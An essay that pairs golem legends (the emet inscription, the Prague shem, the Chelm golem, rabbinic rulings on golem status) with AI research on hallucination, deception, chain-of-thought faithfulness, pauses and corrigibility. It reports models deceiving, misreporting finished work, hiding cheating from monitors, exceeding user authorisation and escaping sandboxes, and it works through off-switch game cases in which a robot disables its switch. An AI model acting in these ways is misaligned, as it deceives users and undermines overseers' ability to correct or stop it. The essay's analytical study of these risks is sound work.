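In the Chelm tradition, the golem lives as long as it wears the word *emet* ("truth", spelled aleph, mem, tav) and dies when a rabbi removes the aleph, leaving *met* ("dead"). In the older sources, the word only brings the clay to life and doesn't mean that the golem knows or tells the truth. Writers on artificial intelligence like the device because it seems to make a machine's power depend on truth.

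### God's seal

In the *Babylonian Talmud* (Shabbat 55a), Rabbi Hanina says that God's seal is *emet*, "truth". He is quoted in a discussion of Ezekiel's vision of a man who goes through Jerusalem marking foreheads with a tav, the last letter of the Hebrew alphabet. In the Talmud's telling, God sends the angel Gabriel to mark the righteous in ink, to protect them from the destroying angels, and the wicked in blood, to give those angels power over them. The rabbis then ask why God chose a tav. Rav answers that it can stand for *tihyeh*, "you shall live", or for *tamut*, "you shall die". Resh Lakish answers that it is the last letter of God's seal.

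This page of the Talmud therefore describes a letter on the forehead that decides between life and death, a few lines from the word *emet*. It would be an obvious model for the golem's inscription. Scholem cites the page in his Jewish Virtual Library entry, but only for the seal, and the accounts of the Chelm golem don't explain where the word came from.

The Jerusalem Talmud, as translated in Hebrew Bible Study's *Talmud for Isaiah 44:6*, also discusses what the seal means. One rabbi says it means that God is a living power and the king of the world. Resh Lakish instead explains it by the letters. Aleph begins the alphabet, mem is its middle and tav is its end, which suits a God who says in Isaiah that he is the first and the last. Mem is the thirteenth of twenty-two letters, just past the middle, but it is the exact middle, fourteenth of twenty-seven, if one also counts the special forms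 that five letters take at the end of a word.

A seal shows who issued a document without guaranteeing that the document is accurate. On the golem's forehead, *emet* works in much the same way as a name of God, and Grimm explained the word to his German readers as "truth" and "God". This may be why the plot of the Chelm story stays the same even though Arnold gives the inscription as *emet* and Emden gives it as a divine name. In the legend of Jeremiah's speaking golem, Jeremiah tears his clothes because erasing the aleph turns "the Lord God is truth" into "the Lord God is dead".

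In the classic Prague story, as told in the Jewish Encyclopedia, the shem is in the golem's mouth rather than on its forehead, so there is no letter to erase. Modern retellings merge the two versions. Labourdette (2025), in *The Golem and the Safeguards*, puts the word *emet* ("truth") on the forehead of the golem of Prague and says that most narratives do the same. He pairs the word with the data and language models behind present-day AI. The comparison is reasonable as a description of what makes each one work, but a language model's training text contains many untrue statements.

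### Does power without truth collapse?

*AI and the Golem* (2025), an essay from the Jewish educational organisation Aish, draws a moral from the inscription. According to its subtitle, the golem story warned centuries ago that raw power without truth collapses to dust. The essay itself mostly uses the word "conscience" instead of "truth". It describes three dangers, which are AI systems copying themselves, drifting from our goals, and following orders too literally, and a perfectly truthful machine could do all three.

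The moral also gets the story backwards. The golem of Chelm grows dangerous while the word "truth" is on its forehead, and it keeps growing until a rabbi removes a letter and it collapses. An older rabbinic passage, quoted by the Steinsaltz Center, comes closer to Aish's moral, though it doesn't mention a golem. In it, each letter of *emet* stands on two legs and each letter of *sheker*, "falsehood", on one, because truth endures and falsehood doesn't.

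As a prediction about AI, the moral could mean that untruthful systems will fail. So far they haven't failed in any obvious way. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with cases that a language model had invented. The technology has spread despite such errors.

The moral could also mean that a system needs accurate information to get anything done. This is much more plausible, because an agent that is wrong about a file's contents will probably break the program it is trying to repair. But accuracy doesn't make anyone honest, since even a swindler needs accurate information about his victim's bank account.

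The word "truth" is too broad to distinguish the ways a chatbot can fail. A chatbot can state an error with confidence, produce text without regard for whether it is true, or deceive, which means giving someone a false impression that conflicts with its own information. These failures have different causes, so a developer who fixes one may not fix the others.

### Why language models guess

AI researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

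Some errors of this kind are almost unavoidable after training on text. A network can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can only give the right date for a birthday if that date was in its training text, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20 per cent of birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, a model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. Similarly, a naturalist who catches many species only once can infer that there are probably many more she hasn't caught.

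They also prove a more general result, which connects making statements with judging them. Suppose we give a model a mixture of true and false statements, half of each, and use the probabilities it assigns to them to sort one from the other. Then, roughly,

rate of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

as long as each question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A model that sorts 10 per cent of statements wrongly should therefore produce errors at least 20 per cent of the time. A model could avoid this by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be no good at predicting text, which is what this stage of training rewards.

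Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance when it is unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often doesn't because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, and k the number of points it loses for an error. The expected score for guessing is

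p − k(1 − p)

and the score for abstaining is 0. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of being right.

| Points lost for an error, k | Expected score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | 0 |

Where errors cost nothing, even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of success beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that an error should cost t / (1 − t) points. Guessing then pays only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

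Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of a largely overlapping list of tests, and adds that training on human ratings rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

Developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores, though they don't normally train it on the test questions. The automatic checks they use in training often score answers the same way, with a point for passing and nothing for admitting failure. A habit of guessing could easily survive that process and show up in ordinary conversation, which could explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays when nobody was grading it.

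Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper support this account. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone. But if each error subtracted one point, it would score 24 − 75 = −51 per hundred questions, compared with 22 − 26 = −4 for the newer model.

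In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, applied this one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Only three models in the original comparison scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same month, had the best accuracy at about 53 per cent. But on the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of declining. For Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got far fewer questions right, that figure was little more than a quarter. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison still shows that a model can get the most questions right and still seldom decline to answer the rest.

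### Indifference to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005, that bullshit is worse than lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without caring whether it is true.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024). They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. A language model produces text that is likely to come next, and the process is the same whether its answer turns out true or false. They call this soft bullshit, meaning speech without concern for truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and they are less certain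 that ChatGPT qualifies.

Their argument works well for a model trained only to predict text, but it is weaker for one with later training, which can reward correct answers directly. The SimpleQA figures are also a problem for it. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had declined half the questions at random, its correct answers should have roughly halved. Instead, its rate of correct answers was only 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its rate of wrong answers was 49 points lower. The comparison is rough because these are different models, but the newer one evidently declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. Something in the network distinguished those questions from the others and influenced the answer.

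Other training can push a model towards indifference. Liang and colleagues measured this in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) with an index based on Frankfurt's distinction. They took the probability a model assigned to a statement when asked privately, as it were, and recorded whether it asserted the statement to a user. If r is the correlation between the two, the index is

1 − |r|

A model that asserts exactly what it rates as probable has r = 1 and an index of 0. A consistent liar, who always asserts the opposite, has r = −1 and also gets 0, because his statements depend on the truth as closely as an honest person's do. If the assertions are unrelated to the probabilities, the index is 1. Liang and colleagues found that training on human approval raised the index. The models still had much the same information about the facts, but their statements to users depended on it less.

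### Measuring deception

To show that a model has lied, researchers need evidence of what it treats as true when it has no reason to say otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) first asks each model neutral questions to establish its view of a fact. It then gives the model a role with a reason to say something else, such as a publicist protecting a client, and compares the answers. None of the thirty models tested was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

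These models were largely doing what the role required. A press officer who lies for a client is dishonest but also obedient, so the experiment mainly shows how readily the models deceived others when asked. It doesn't show that they would deceive the person giving the orders.

Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied that more worrying case in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They put models in situations that gave them a reason to withhold or distort information that mattered to the task, such as a test where doing too well would have unwelcome consequences. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13 per cent of these trials. After the researchers trained it to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

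That is a large improvement, but part of it may be specific to tests. After the training, the model said more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that it behaved better when it said this. The 13 per cent is also not the rate to expect in everyday use, because the researchers designed the situations to tempt the model.

OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had found deception in 4.8 per cent of o3's responses, and in 2.1 per cent of those from GPT-5 with reasoning, in a sample of conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. Its examples included claims to have finished work that the model had not done. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI treated this as a test of honesty, but it is hard to say whether o3 was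 lying about an image or just guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did about the birthday. That depends on whether anything inside the network registered that the image was missing, which the rate doesn't measure.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text reliably showed what led to the answer, deception would be much easier to catch. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that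 mentioned it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints, rewarding it for following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most versions of the experiment its reasoning mentioned following the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

METR replied a few months later, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that these hints were too easy. A model can pick up a professor's opinion without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the model had to work them out, it nearly always did so in writing. This is a good reason to keep monitoring written reasoning, because a model would probably need to write down part of an elaborate scheme. The result is less reassuring about simple influences, such as a user's obvious wish to hear a particular answer.

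Developers can also spoil this evidence by training on it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that wrote "Let's hack" before it sabotaged tests. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it kept cheating in many cases but stopped mentioning the cheating.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, these problems led OpenAI to drop the planned October launch of a major model, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation or telling users about its work.

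Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had got better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Misreporting makes that trade-off worse, because a user can correct an agent that admits it overstepped but may never find out if the agent leaves this out of its report.

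All of this comes from OpenAI's own tests, mostly as reported in one Wall Street Journal article. None of the coverage includes rates, so the model can't be compared with o3 or GPT-5. But OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in releasing the model, which makes its admission more credible.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the underlying base model, look for the root cause of the deception, and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. But if the grader, whether a person or a program, can't tell an accurate account from a plausible one, training will reward both. OpenAI researchers had some success getting around this problem in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025). They had a version of GPT-5 write a separate confession after each answer and scored the confession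 only for honesty, so that admitting a fault never lowered the score for the task. Averaged over their tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases.

The golem of Prague can't fail in this way, because it is mute and can't report on its work. It can mislead people by its appearance, as Rosenberg's golem does outside the ghetto, but it can't lie to the rabbi. In the versions that have the word "truth", the rabbi wrote even that. To find out whether the golem has fetched the water, he looks in the barrel. A person who has left an AI agent to work on a program all day often starts with the agent's own summary, and checking that summary properly can take nearly as long as doing the work.

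## How the golem is stopped

A rabbi whose golem has flooded the kitchen can still stop it by pulling out the slip or rubbing out a letter. The legends assume several things that engineers can't: the maker knows how to stop the golem, he can get close enough to do it, he notices the trouble in time, and the golem doesn't expect to be stopped.

### The forgotten Friday

The rabbi of Prague removes the shem, the slip that animates the golem, every Friday for religious reasons. This is also good engineering practice, because each week he confirms that removing the slip still stops the golem and that he can still reach it. When he forgets one Friday and the golem rages, he is still able to walk up to it and stop it by pulling out the slip.

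Rabbi Benjamin Blech used this scene in 2014, after the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In The Forward's *Stephen Hawking's Worst Nightmare?*, Blech called the forgotten shem "something akin to a computer programmer's error". But a programmer's error is a fault in the instructions, and nothing is wrong with the golem's. The Maharal is more like an operator who skips a step, and sooner or later every operator does. Even if he forgot only one Friday in a thousand, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years, or 520 Fridays, would be

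1 − 0.999⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.41

The Prague golem runs until somebody stops it. It would be better if the shem wore off every Friday unless the rabbi renewed it. Then, if he forgot, the golem would stop and a few buckets of water would go unfetched.

The same year, The Jewish Chronicle compared the golem with the work of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had imagined a superintelligent computer that destroys humanity because it is devoted to making paperclips. In the older ritual, the maker can undo the process by walking backwards around the figure. The newspaper concluded from this that only people who can reverse the process should start it, and only under supervision. That is a sensible rule about who may build a golem, but the ritual would not work as an emergency stop, because the golem has to stand still while its maker circles it, seven times by some accounts.

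### A letter out of reach

In Arnold's version, Elijah of Chelm could have removed the aleph on any day before his golem grew too tall for him to reach it. The golem's height also understates the danger, because its weight grows faster. If a clay man of ordinary height weighs about 130 kilograms, one twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, over a tonne, because it is also twice as wide and twice as deep. Elijah orders the golem to take off its boots so that he can reach the aleph, but when he removes it, the clay falls on him and crushes him to death.

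The trick works only because the golem doesn't connect the order with the letter. Wiener retells a similar story from the *Thousand and One Nights*, in which a fisherman opens a jar and frees a jinni who intends to kill him. The fisherman flatters the jinni into showing him how such a great being could fit into such a small jar, then puts the lid back on. A language model's training text almost certainly includes both stories, as well as much writing about how to switch off AI systems. Developers therefore can't count on the model being ignorant of such methods, though knowing about them gives it no reason to resist.

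Emden's version leaves out the boots, and Elijah escapes with a scarred face. It is the only Chelm story in which the golem might be resisting, though Emden doesn't make clear whether it meant to hurt him. Elijah survives because he acts before the golem grows out of his reach, so this version suits arguments for early precautions. A February 2026 essay in The Jewish Press used it that way, urging Modern Orthodox leaders to work out an ethic of AI before "the AI golem grows too big to be contained". The essay warned that putting up guardrails after that would take a great and painful effort, if it were possible at all.

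Elijah's golem grows overnight on its own, but an AI model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model becomes more capable mainly when its developer trains a new version, adds tools or gives it more computing time, and people decide whether to take each of these steps. But Elijah can see how tall his golem is, whereas developers have to estimate a model's abilities with tests. By 2026, METR's longest tasks were no longer enough to measure the strongest models.

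### A handle and a fail-safe

The handle that Wiener wanted in a self-steering car helps only if the passenger notices in time that the car is heading for a tree. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a passenger might need to look up and grab the handle. A person supervising an AI agent can also react too late. An agent that takes one step every five seconds completes 720 steps in an hour, so a supervisor who checks hourly may find that the damage happened at step 12, one minute after the last check.

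Fail-safe devices make a machine fail harmlessly, even when nobody is watching. Wiener's example is a pump that breaks down by emptying itself of water instead of exploding under pressure. A shem that wore off every Friday would also be fail-safe. But Wiener warned that some dangers "do not bear a label on their face", and nobody can design a harmless failure for a problem that nobody has thought of. Elijah recognised that his golem was growing, and his trick with the boots was a good answer to that, but he hadn't considered where the clay would land.

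### Corrigibility

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad lists four conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break. As it develops, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down.

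The golem of Chelm tolerates shutdown well and, being mute, has few chances to deceive anyone, but it fails to preserve its maker's control as it grows. Its maker, Elijah, could have tested its obedience every morning without detecting this problem.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a narrower definition. An agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Jeremiah's golem breaks the rule against causing shutdown, because it persuades its makers to destroy it. Thorstad leaves that rule out. He sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. A golem that expects to lead people into idolatry has a good case for doing so.

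A machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Thornley proved more precisely that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give up something they value to do so.

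Thorstad thinks such arguments need many more assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, and it may care more about respecting what people want than about staying on. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when he asks. This shows that an agent can want something and still give it up on request, although most dogs need training to do so. Some tests have found models interfering with their own shutdown, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to support predictions of catastrophe.

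### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off.

In their model, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and leaving the person free to press the switch. Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +40 to her with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4. The expected values are

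act at once: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (−60) = 24 − 24 = 0

switch itself off: 0

defer to a person who judges rightly: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24

Deferring works best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always judges rightly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and does strictly better whenever it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

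The robot gains because it learns about its plan from her decision whether to switch it off. If lightning were equally likely to disable the robot whatever it was planning, the robot would learn nothing from a strike and would be better off with a lightning rod.

The result also depends on how uncertain the robot is about the action's value. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth +40, and that she wrongly presses the switch 10 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and acting is worth 40, so a robot that cares only about her interests should disable the switch. Sometimes this is the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. In Wegener's film, a small girl happens to be right when she stops the golem by taking its amulet.

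Most cases lie between certainty and the original odds. Suppose the action is worth +40 with probability p and −60 otherwise, and the person misjudges good and bad actions alike 10 per cent of the time.

| p | Act at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 31.8 |
| 0.95 | 35 | 33.9 |
| 1.00 | 40 | 36 |

For p = 0.95, for example, deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 40 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 60 = 33.9. The two options are worth the same when p is about 0.93. Above that, the robot overrides her, even though its goal has not changed.

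Other researchers have allowed for more kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of mistakes and any starting beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is less than fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants can't choose a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that giving the robot more doubt than the evidence justifies makes it more willing to wait but less useful.

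### Objections to the game

The most basic objection is that the game assumes a robot that is already trying to serve a person's interests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this point and calls building such a machine "a difficult open problem". The robot with the water barrel is trying to deliver litres of water. If its owner reaches for the switch, it may infer that she is unhappy about the floor, but her happiness isn't part of its score.

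Even a machine built to serve people could contain a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has put a plus where a minus belongs in the machine's account of human values. In half of those cases, the error makes the machine count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54, and it ignores an order to shut down because no order can correct the sign. This happens 5 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The machine can never gain more than 2 when it works properly, so people would be better off without it.

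Carey then makes the machine obey the shutdown order automatically, whatever it calculates. If people give the right instructions, they now get 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9. He concludes that the theorems about the off-switch game are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The shem is such a button, because pulling it out works whatever the golem is trying to do. But Carey also shows that the faulty machine will avoid the button if it can, which puts its makers in Elijah's position.

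Poor communication can also undo the result. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adapts an example of Russell's about Rob, an AI assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob thinks that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. There is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and if she does it is worth 45 on average, so asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking wins by only half a point. Now let e be the chance that Rob mishears yes as no or no as yes. The value of asking becomes

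0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

and falls below 40 once e is more than about 1.2 per cent. A slightly bad phone line is enough to make Rob book the hotel without asking.

Neth also questions whether machines would always choose to learn what people prefer. The proof assumes that Rob maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. A designer might reasonably prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, but such a machine will sometimes avoid information because it could be misleading.

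The person in the game also knows everything the robot does, which is a strange assumption about powerful AI. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

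| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational person.

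The problem is that the assistant can't tell her what it knows. If it could say which code it had, she could decide every case correctly and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. A language model can communicate, so unlike a mute golem, it isn't stuck with the worse arrangement. But Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with none.

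These objections leave the original proof intact but show that it applies only under demanding conditions, which language models are far from meeting. Neth notes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The game therefore gives no reason to expect present systems to leave their off switches alone. It is more useful as advice to designers, who should avoid building machines that are too sure of what people want.

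### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced systems. Beyond Berlin's *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* compares this with the Maharal's Friday routine, on the principle that creation also needs to rest. Anthropic asked for less than a weekly rest, because it wanted only the option to slow or pause. It also said a pause would be hard to arrange, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. A credible agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who decides.

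The Sabbath begins at sunset on Friday and ends at nightfall on Saturday, and rabbis settle doubtful cases. Everyone in the community stops work at the same time, so an observant baker doesn't lose customers to another observant baker.

In 2026, AI companies paused some of their work, each on its own terms. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the July break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path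 to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* disclosed that the company had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that internal use of the models also resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

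During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. Such testing is a reasonable response to Wiener's warning about unrecognised dangers because it can reveal them before they cause harm, but it can't show that the agents found every weakness.

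On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also reported several vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The reviews are closer than the earlier pauses to the Maharal's practice of stopping the golem every Friday, because they take place whether or not anything has gone wrong.

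The pauses show that a company can stop training its most valuable models and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for long. The September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI decided when to begin it, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. Eleven days is a short delay in a race that has gone on for years, so we can't infer from it whether the company would stop for eleven months if safety required it.

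### Removing the word from software

There is only one golem of Prague, and removing the shem from its mouth stops it. A language model is a set of files, and a company may run thousands of copies in several data centres. The company can still stop them quickly if every copy is on computers it controls. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, because users reached the model through OpenAI's servers and the company had an earlier version to restore.

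It is different once a developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download. Suppose a thousand people have copies and the developer asks them all to delete the files. If each of them complies with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The developer can stop distributing the model and warn people not to use it, but it can't take the word back. Nor does switching off a model on the company's own servers destroy it. The files usually stay in storage, like the clay in the synagogue attic, and someone can load them again.

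Stopping an AI agent can therefore mean several things. A user can interrupt its current task, an administrator can cancel its passwords, and a developer can withdraw the model from service or stop training the next one. Interrupting the task leaves the agent's passwords valid, and cancelling the passwords doesn't undo an email it has already sent. The rabbi has only one thing to remember, but somebody stopping an AI agent has to know which of these actions the situation calls for.

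The people who rely on a system can also make it hard to stop. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. Those users mostly missed a familiar chatbot. A company that has handed its accounts or customer service to an AI system has more to lose. The Maharal's household can go back to carrying its own water without the golem, but the company may no longer employ the people who used to do the work.

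The off-switch game leaves out the harm that switching off can do, because it sets the value of switching off at 0. Suppose switching off does 70 points of harm, because the company's other work stops too. A person who knows that the proposed action will do 60 points of harm should then let it go ahead, even though the switch works, she can reach it, and the machine does nothing to prevent her from pressing it. The company can reduce the harm of switching off only in advance, for instance by keeping staff who can do the work by hand and by practising the switch-off while nothing is wrong.

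## Who answers for the golem, and whether it counts as a person

In the legends, rabbis destroy their golems without a trial, and nobody accuses them of murder. Two eighteenth-century descendants of Elijah of Chelm considered whether doing this was wrong. They came to the subject through a question about prayer, and writers on artificial intelligence now cite their answers when discussing the status of machines. The golem's status also affects who is responsible for the damage it does, because a servant that counts as a person can be blamed itself.

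### The tenth man

Some Jewish prayers, such as the Kaddish, require a quorum of ten. Zvi Ashkenazi, who died in 1718, asked whether a man made with *Sefer Yetzirah* could be one of them. He did so in *Chakham Tzvi 93*, a responsum, or rabbi's written answer to a question of Jewish law. He raised the question because people had testified that his ancestor Elijah made such a man.

He saw an argument on each side. The Bible says that God will be sanctified among "the children of Israel", which seems to leave out a creature with no Israelite parents. But the Talmud treats anyone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, citing a verse that credits King Saul's daughter Michal with five sons whom her sister Merav bore and Michal raised. By that reasoning, a golem might be the child of the righteous man who made it.

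Ashkenazi ruled that a golem cannot count toward a quorum, because Rabbi Zeira destroyed the man Rava had made. If that man could have counted, he would have had a holy use, and Zeira should not have destroyed him.

Modern summaries tend to give a different argument. According to Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans*, Ashkenazi reasoned that the creature had never been fully human, since nobody considered Zeira a murderer. Ambrus (2020), in *The Golem Legend and the Enigma of Facebook*, explains the ruling in much the same way. Ashkenazi does say that killing a golem isn't murder, but he bases this on Genesis. In Hebrew, the verse "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed" can also refer to the blood of "man within man", which would protect only someone who formed inside a mother. He admits that the verse has other interpretations. His ruling about the quorum depends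 on the golem's usefulness, not on whether it had a right to live.

The argument is fragile, because Zeira may have had ten men already or may not have been thinking about prayer at all. It has still lasted well, and Grossman (2024) points out that the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard modern guide to Jewish practice, refers to it.

Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden, who recorded the family story of the scratched face, couldn't see why his father had found the question difficult. Emden argued that a golem can't rank above a deaf-mute, an insane person or a child, and none of them counts towards the ten. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, reprints the Hebrew text, in which Emden adds that these people are full Israelites and that anyone who kills them is guilty. They have at least a little understanding, and the child will gain more, while the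 golem has none.

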